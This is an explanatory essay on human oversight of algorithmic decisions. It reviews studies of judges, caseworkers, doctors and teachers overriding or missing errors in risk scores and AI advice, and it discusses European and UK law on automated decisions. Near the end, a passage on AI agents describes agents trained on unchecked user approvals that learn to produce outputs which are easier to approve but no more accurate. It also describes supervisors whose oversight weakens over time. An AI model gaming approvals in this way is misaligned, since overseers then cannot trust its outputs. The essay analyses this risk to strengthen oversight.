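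Suppose the benefits office's program ranks claims by risk better than any officer can, but the manager lowers the threshold for investigation from 70 to 40, so the program marks many more honest people. An officer who overrides most of the new marks will improve the office's decisions even though she predicts fraud less well than the program does. Her overrides make up for a badly chosen threshold, and the manager could get the same benefit, probably more reliably, by raising the threshold back to 70.

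Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the effect on close cases can be large even when the average effect is small. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can presumably point to it if that person commits a crime.

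Judges did not all follow the recommendations to the same extent, and this had an unintended effect. In a 2023 version of the study, Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A program may therefore give two people the same score and still make their treatment less equal, because judges choose whose recommendations to override.

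Public pressure also changes how often judges override algorithms, without clearly improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct by defendants changed little, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

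### Young offenders in Virginia

In bail cases, the law restricts judges to predicting risk. Sentencing has other purposes, including punishment in proportion to blame, so a judge's override may be deliberate and defensible even if it makes the prediction worse.

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for certain people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. The state recommended diversion, such as probation instead of jail, for those who scored below a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were much alike except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated,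 and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced the courts, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the score was introduced. The eligible group's overall imprisonment rate did not change, because harsher sentences for high scorers offset more lenient ones for low scorers. Reoffending should have fallen if this change in sentencing had put more of the riskiest people in prison, but the researchers found no robust evidence of a fall.

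Part of the explanation is which defendants the judges chose to divert. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Young people reoffend more than most, so age strongly affects the score, and judges who set age aside lost much of the score's predictive value. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated every judge following the recommendations, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 15 points relative to older defendants', compared with an actual rise of 4 points.

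Courts have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were pursuing that aim rather than misjudging the risk. In the version published in 2024, they report that strictly following the score would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. More data on reoffending can't show whether that trade-off is a good one.

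Judges' other aims do not justify every departure from the score. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Mercy explains leniency towards a 19-year-old, but not this racial difference. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, that also found apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

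Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges' reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions. If so, earlier research has exaggerated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this by repeating their analysis for separate groups of defendants, including older and younger ones. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the program. If leniency towards the young fully explained this, judges should have matched the program among older defendants.

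Virginia also had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the guidelines' recommended maximum sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared the political consequences if the offender committed another crime. They can't confirm this, but it is consistent with Albright's explanation. If they are right, some judges gave shorter sentences because the score made it politically safer, not because it changed their minds.

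### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls to the child-protection service decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of a program that scores each report for risk. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of such screening that are more favourable to human judgment than the research on bail.

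De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined cases in which the program had displayed a miscalculated risk score. Staff were less likely to follow these scores than correctly calculated ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. The program had no information about the error and could not flag it, so staff must have been responding to something else, perhaps what the caller said or the family's records.

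The benefits office had a similar fault when its program treated some missing wages as zero. If officers followed 80 of every 100 correct "investigate" marks but only 60 of every 100 faulty ones, that would be good evidence that they notice when something is wrong. But 60 of every 100 faulty marks would still lead to an investigation, and being less likely to follow a faulty mark is a much weaker achievement than catching it. The comparison also doesn't show whether officers were right to override the correct marks they rejected.

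Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation was 9% with the staff's decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had acted on the scores alone. The 20% figure is a calculation, since the county never let the program decide by itself.

A smaller gap is a benefit if the score exaggerated the danger to Black children, for instance because the authorities had kept more records on their families. But the gap can also shrink if staff overlook Black children who need help, or investigate more white families without good reason. To find out which happened, researchers would need to know what happened to the children afterwards, including those whose cases the county did not investigate. The study measures whether two groups were treated equally, which should be one goal of a child-protection service, but it does not show whether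 the staff's overrides made children safer.

### Two scores for one applicant

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a kind of arbitrariness that an algorithm's developers can't fully avoid carries over into experts' decisions. Two equally good models often give the same person different scores, which computer scientists call *predictive multiplicity*. If a student wins a university place because the developers happened to use one model instead of the other, it is hard to tell a rejected applicant that she lost on merit.

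The researchers worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

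The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average gap of about two points. These applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase, from 4% to 5%, would make an applicant a quarter more likely to succeed. The experiment could have missed an effect of that size.

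The result also has two possible explanations, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it while sensibly ignoring small differences between scores. Either would protect applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but in the first case the score would be of little use. The experiment can't show whether the officers chose better students than a model would have, because a university selects for many qualities and there is no agreed list of applicants who deserved a place.

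The form of the advice may help to explain why these officers hardly changed their decisions, whereas the bail and sentencing judges changed theirs. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files might deserve attention. It did not attach a decision to any score, so an officer who disagreed with a 7 had no recommendation to override. In Virginia, by contrast, a ticked box on the cover sheet meant that diversion counted as complying with the guidelines, so the judge no longer had to justify it in writing.

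### Which overrides help?

These studies make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they first seem to.

| Decision | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Judges who saw the score, against the score alone | Most judges predicted worse, about 10% better |
| Bail, randomised trial | Judges with the score, against judges without it | No detectable difference in errors |
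| Sentencing, Virginia | Courts before and after the score | No robust fall in reoffending |
| Child protection, wrong scores | Staff's response to wrong and correct scores | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Child protection, race | Staff who saw the score, against the score alone | Smaller racial gap |
| University admissions | Officers who saw the higher or the lower of two scores | No detectable difference in admissions |

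Only the first comparison directly measures whether professionals' overrides made predictions more accurate than the program's, and its results are mostly unfavourable to the professionals. The child-protection studies are more encouraging, but they did not directly measure accuracy gains from overrides.

Both groups of bail judges read the same kind of report, but the better judges gained from their private information, while the weaker ones would have done better without it. A manager who gives officers more information about each claimant may therefore make some of their overrides worse. Evidence from medicine is also divided. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) in which doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder mostly had no measurable justification. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their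 close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Professionals have a better chance of improving a decision when the program's data is wrong. An officer with a payslip in front of her can see that a recorded wage of zero is wrong, even if she has no special talent for predicting fraud. Her override corrects a fact, whereas the weaker bail judges mostly changed the weight given to facts that were already correct. An office could reasonably make it easy to correct facts and ask for more evidence before allowing staff to reweigh them.

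Feedback might teach people which facts deserve weight, and Angelova and colleagues recommend telling judges more about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. None of these studies tested the idea, and its effect would depend on which cases judges heard about. If a judge learns that 30 of 150 defendants who committed misconduct had no telephone, she may decide that lacking one is a warning sign. But if 170 of the 850 who behaved well also had none, the proportion is 20% in both groups, and lacking a telephone doesn't help her predict misconduct. A judge who hears only about failures, as judges do when a released defendant commits a notorious crime, could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate reports.

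Professionals who override an algorithm less often are not always better at it. In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found, as Angelova and colleagues report, that managers with high override rates made worse hires. Among the bail judges, however, the frequency of overrides had no clear relation to their quality. An office that disciplined its most frequent overriders might therefore lose some of its most skilled decision-makers as well as its least skilled.

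The office would need to compare each officer's overrides with what later turned out to be true, which takes a great many cases. With an average of about 600 decisions per judge, the bail researchers could estimate that roughly one judge in ten beat the program, but they could not reliably identify which ones.

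## Why do people miss the errors they are asked to catch?

An officer can correct a false wage record only if she notices that it is false. Human oversight usually depends on someone noticing errors, but experiments with simulated cockpits, medical scans and school marks have all found people failing to catch a machine's errors. People miss them for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

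### Wrong marks and missing marks

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The officer makes an error of *commission* if the benefits program marks a claim "investigate" because a wage record is missing, and she opens an investigation although the payslip is in the file. She makes an error of *omission* if the program marks a fraudulent claim "pay" and she approves it without noticing that two documents name different employers.

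In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), participants did a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than participants without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

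Experienced professionals make these errors too. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of a system's incorrect advice. In another study, physicians interpreted electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice, but when some of the advice was wrong, they did far worse than they had alone, so lack of skill can't explain the drop.

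Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. If the program marks 800 of 10,000 claims "investigate", officers can check all 800, but any fraud the program missed is among the other 9,200. An essay in Time mentions a study suggesting that people who rely too much on computer aids may also scan the edges of their visual field less.

### The answer seen first

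A recommendation can influence people even if they have no reason to trust it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect is called *anchoring*, and it occurs when a person's estimate stays too close to a number she has already seen.

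A program's output might therefore sway an officer simply because she saw it first, or because it came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested the second possibility with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The mark was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the exercise deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the mark, then asked what mark they would give.

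When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if they believed a colleague had graded the work, and 1.58 points if they believed an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure of a 22% larger error is based on this adjusted estimate; the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

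The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting two points for each correct answer. The mark they were given was three points out, and even those who thought they were correcting a colleague left it more than a point out on average. The AI label made this already poor checking somewhat worse.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability, but they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for harsh and lenient marks alike. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* acknowledges a related limit. An experiment that changes only a source's name can't separate a response to the label from a response to what people assume about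 the source's quality or accountability.

### Rare failures and lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave an operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But people are bad at watching for rare events. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand also loses the skill to do so, and may know too little about its current state to step in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

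Rarity alone can make people miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for tools in images of cluttered bags. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. They had become used to finding nothing and stopped searching sooner.

A better program can leave fewer errors in the end even if the person checking it catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a program gets 150 of 1,000 claims wrong and an officer catches 80% of those errors, so 30 remain. If a new version gets only 10 wrong, she might catch 40% of them, leaving 6. But her review has become much less useful, because she now has to read 1,000 files to correct 4 errors instead of 120.

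The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

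The study was observational, so part of the fall may have other causes, such as a change in which patients the doctors examined without AI. Doctors also find more polyps when using AI than in conventional colonoscopies, according to an analysis of 43 clinical trials reported by Knowable Magazine. If AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 34%, but working with it lowers her unaided rate to 22%, her patients as a group still benefit if she has AI for more than half of her examinations. But she has become worse at finding what the AI misses, and oversight depends on that skill.

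### Time and the cost of disagreeing

An officer may have the skill to catch an error but no time to look for it. Suppose an AI agent prepares 200 decisions a day, and she needs six minutes to compare a wage record with a bank statement for each one. Checking every decision would take 20 hours, so she has to choose which ones to approve unchecked before she knows which contain errors.

AI agents that stop to ask permission can create a similar problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop checking them closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the rules of thumb that software developers use to cope with such work. Mitchell and colleagues mention two of these, noting that experienced developers may rely on an agent's plan to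 predict what it will do and may assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These shortcuts save time but fail if the agent departs from its plan or makes a mistake that the tests don't cover.

People are also less likely to correct an error when correcting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply it accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The benefits office creates the same incentive when an officer can agree with one click but must write a justification to disagree.

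A heavy workload doesn't always make people more compliant. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts from medical software as they received more of them. Busy people seem to choose whichever response takes less effort, which means dismissing an alert that requires extra work but agreeing to a request for approval. Time pressure can also strengthen anchoring, according to Rastogi and colleagues (2022), cited in Beck and colleagues.

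### When people reject good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in 2015, after experiments in which people forecast outcomes such as business students' performance. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

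Aversion is more likely after people see an algorithm fail. Beck and colleagues report that automation bias is stronger when an algorithm has shown superior performance, and that users rely on a system more if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. An officer who discovers in her first week that the program flagged an honest widow may distrust it for a long time, while one who never learns how her cases turned out has little reason to doubt it. Task difficulty and knowledge of AI also influence whether people rely on an algorithm too much or too little.

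*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how the same physician can dismiss a correct AI suggestion in favour of a first impression, but accept an incorrect one that agrees with what they already suspected.

An officer who overrides the algorithm freely may catch more of its errors than a colleague does and still get fewer claims right, so a manager who counts only caught errors will overlook algorithm aversion.

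### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports an experiment that found both errors within a single session. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still working under supervision and 11 more experienced doctors.

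Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, and could also see each sound as a graph. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that nine out of ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In that block, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

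Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think about a case themselves instead of just accepting advice.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by always following the AI, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging alone.

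In the group that judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the session, so the sounds had not become noticeably harder. Participants in this group therefore often had the right answer and gave it up. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer there replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

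Schlicker and colleagues predicted that people would perform better if they judged before seeing the AI's answer, but overall they did not. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so this gap could be due to chance and is too weak to show that judging first does harm.

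After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

A calculation suggests why thinking first was not enough. Suppose a participant gets 80% of sounds right alone, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI about roughly three sounds in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. She could notice the increase, but a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. If she believes the AI is 96% accurate, she should expect it to be right in 86% of their disagreements, so it is reasonable for her to give way. If she knew its accuracy had dropped to 60%, she should expect that figure to be only 27%. Her mistake would be to keep believing the advertised accuracy, and thinking harder about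 each sound would not correct it.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

Reliability always fell in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched graphs, so the experiment can't separate the effects of order, wrong answers and mismatched graphs. The participants also had no patient to examine. Real faults may be subtler than a complete collapse, and real doctors are often tired or interrupted, which would make errors harder to spot. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output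 fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

### What helps people catch errors?

Cognitive forcing had looked more promising in earlier work. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

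*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a similar benefit in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The trainees received advice about teaching plans, and each misleading version contained one central error in professional-sounding prose.

These results may differ from those of the heart-sound trial because participants could check the content of the advice. A trainee can look for flaws in the reasoning behind a teaching plan, but the heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". The tasks and participants also differed in other ways, so this explanation is tentative. Judging first should still work better against anchoring than against misplaced trust, because it makes people form their own opinion but doesn't help them decide when to keep it.

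An office can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers notice them. Neely recommends these *seeded errors*, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose the benefits office plants 50 false marks and its officers catch 30. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to disprove a claim that they catch nearly everything. The planted errors need to resemble real faults, and somebody has to remove any missed ones before a claimant is affected. Planting errors may also keep officers searching, since people in the luggage experiment missed fewer tools when tools were common. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff performance.

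Training in AI does not always prevent people from missing its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower. According to a newsletter by Patel, the first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, and three of the six cases contained errors.

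Patel takes this as evidence that better education isn't the solution, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The 11.6-point gap also may not come entirely from following bad advice. The first group had good advice on all six cases and the second on only three, so the second group would probably have scored lower even if it had rejected every error.

People could learn from outcomes when to distrust a program, but they may not do so readily. Vinas, Blanco and Matute found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

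Paying people for accuracy may not help much either, since performance bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate. An office might therefore choose sceptical reviewers, though they might reject more good advice than bad if the program is nearly always right. The experiment didn't test removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A small bonus for accuracy is unlikely to have much effect on an officer who has to close 200 files a day.

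### Do AI agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's irony worse. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to supervise the agents as they work. Supervisors need knowledge of the task, critical judgment and an awareness of what the agent is doing. People keep up these abilities by doing the work themselves, but the agent now does it for them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

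Unchecked approvals may also create a feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success when training an agent, a tired user who approves a confident summary without checking it helps reward confident summaries. The next version may then produce outputs that are easier to approve but no more accurate, even if nobody intends this.

The claim that people are unreliable overseers has the strongest evidence, with support from the experiments on automation bias, rare targets and heart sounds. But the heart-sound participants failed within a single session, far too soon for the AI to have weakened their skills. Their unaided accuracy also didn't fall, which suggests that loss of ability was not the problem.

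There is less evidence that supervising agents damages people's abilities over time. The colonoscopy study is the closest, but its doctors were performing examinations with AI assistance, not supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' accounts of losing touch with code they have to review, and early evidence that people who use language models to write essays show reduced brain connectivity. But reduced connectivity may only mean that they are making less effort at the time, and it doesn't show that they would write worse without the model a month later.

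Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. That is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be more demanding, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice. People might learn which of an agent's actions deserve attention, at least if they find out about its mistakes.

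The effect may depend on the kind of oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. An officer who thoroughly audits ten finished cases a day may get a lot of practice at judging claims, while one who approves hundreds of steps as they appear may get almost none.

The benefits office could test this by giving officers a set of files with planted errors before they start supervising an agent, and a similar set six months later. It would compare their results with those of colleagues who still decided claims by hand. If the supervisors got worse, the office could tell them which files contained an error and ask them to look again. Officers who found the errors on the second reading would still have the skill but would have stopped looking closely, so a smaller caseload would probably help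 them more than retraining.

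## Must a person decide, and who answers for the result?

If officers miss many of the program's errors and add some of their own, the benefits office might stop asking them to approve refusals. Many people would object even if the program made fewer mistakes than the officers, because they also care about how the office treats claimants. Some of their objections can be met only if a person makes the decision, while for others it is enough that the claimant can later reach someone with the power to change it.

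### What a claimant might want from a person

A claimant may want somebody to consider her own circumstances, which a score can't do because it compares her with past claimants who had similar files. Officers generalise too, as when they distrust a handwritten payslip because of what they know about other payslips. But an officer can phone the claimant to ask about this one, and may learn something the form has no box for, such as that the claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed. The Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgment indispensable in bank lending for a similar reason, particularly in ambiguous cases. If a refusal would cost the claimant her rent money, someone needs to hear her before it takes effect, since a later apology won't get her home back. She doesn't need a hearing if the program is going to pay her.

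A refusal also needs a reason that the claimant can dispute, such as "Your savings exceed the limit", which a simple program can produce by comparing two numbers. Resemblance to claims labelled fraudulent is not enough, because it is no legal ground for refusing a benefit. A learned score based on that resemblance may justify a closer look, but somebody then has to find a fact that justifies the refusal. This requirement allows automatic refusals under a clear rule, but not refusals based on a learned score alone, whoever signs the letter. An officer's signature doesn't guarantee a genuine reason, since the officer can follow the score first and look for a legal ground afterwards.

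Appeals need a person for a more practical reason. If the claimant sends the same data back to the same program, she'll get the same score, so someone must be able to consider evidence the program didn't have. But an appeal helps only those who make one. If the program wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year, 100 of them appeal and 80 win, the appeal body has corrected most of the errors brought to it, but 920 people still go without money the office owes them. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data-protection supervisor, points out that some people may not know a program was involved. An office that relies on appeals therefore has to check other files for the same mistake whenever an appeal succeeds.

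People also have to choose between the office's aims, because no data can settle how many false accusations are worth making to catch one fraud. They can make this choice once, when they set the threshold, and defend it in public. If every officer makes it separately for every claim, the office will treat people with identical files differently. Officers still need some discretion for situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

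Somebody has to be answerable for refusing a claim, which means explaining the refusal, correcting it if it was wrong and accepting the consequences if it was careless. That person need not have handled the claim. For example, a minister can answer for a million refusal letters she never read, as long as she could have stopped them from being sent.

Another reason for having a person decide is harder to satisfy with an appeal. Some people think that a decision to send a man to prison should come from a person who can understand what prison would mean to him. Someone can be right to want this even if a judge's sentences are no more accurate than a program's. This reason is much weaker when the decision is whether a bank balance exceeds a limit.

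The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. Human error harms other claimants. In the earlier example, an officer who overrode the program too freely reduced correct decisions from 850 to 830 in 1,000, so giving all 1,000 people a human decision would mean 20 more wrong answers. Officers are also inconsistent, and a claimant has little reason to value a person's attention if the result depends on which person she gets.

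These objections are strong against requiring an officer to decide every claim, but weaker against requiring an officer to hear the claimant before a refusal that depends on disputed facts or would cause immediate harm. For most other claims, a quick and well-publicised appeal would give the claimant nearly everything she could want from a human decision.

### What the law requires

European law makes a similar compromise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give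 their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one company could calculate a score and leave the formal refusal to another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the weights behind it secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

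The court ruled that producing the score could itself be the automated decision, because a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score had not counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, and the bank could not have done so because it had no access to the calculation. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

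The ruling depends on how strongly the later decision draws on the score. If officers in the benefits office refused 98 of every 100 marked claims after a glance, a claimant could argue that the mark was the decision. She might not win, because the court was worried about a gap between separate organisations, and here one office both marks the claims and decides them. A mark that only starts an investigation might also have too small an effect to count, unless the office stops her payments in the meantime. The country's legislature could also authorise automatic refusals. The text that accompanies Article 22 gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise, but the CJEU says such a law must at least give people the right to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

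A decision can count as automated even when a person reviews it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a court case in which four Uber drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

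The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, but as of December 2026 the EU has not done so. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's revised draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to keep the looser test of necessity. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

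The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules, in force since February 2026, that let an organisation automate most significant decisions. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, which a benefits office often holds. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a decision should still count as solely automated if an officer clicks "accept" without reading the file.

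The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by regulating the system as well as its use. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to confirm each result, except in some uses of biometric identification. Another provision requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

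AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits is on the high-risk list, but these duties do not apply to it yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council adopted a law on 29 June 2026 that postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*.

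Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and users. The supplier must enable officers to be aware of the bias. But an on-screen warning is little help to an officer who has 90 seconds per file, and her manager, not the supplier, sets her caseload.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The researcher Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing expected of them. He also argues that by promising a safeguard that does not work, the policies give governments an excuse to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms and let the officials and vendors responsible shift blame to the people overseeing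 them.

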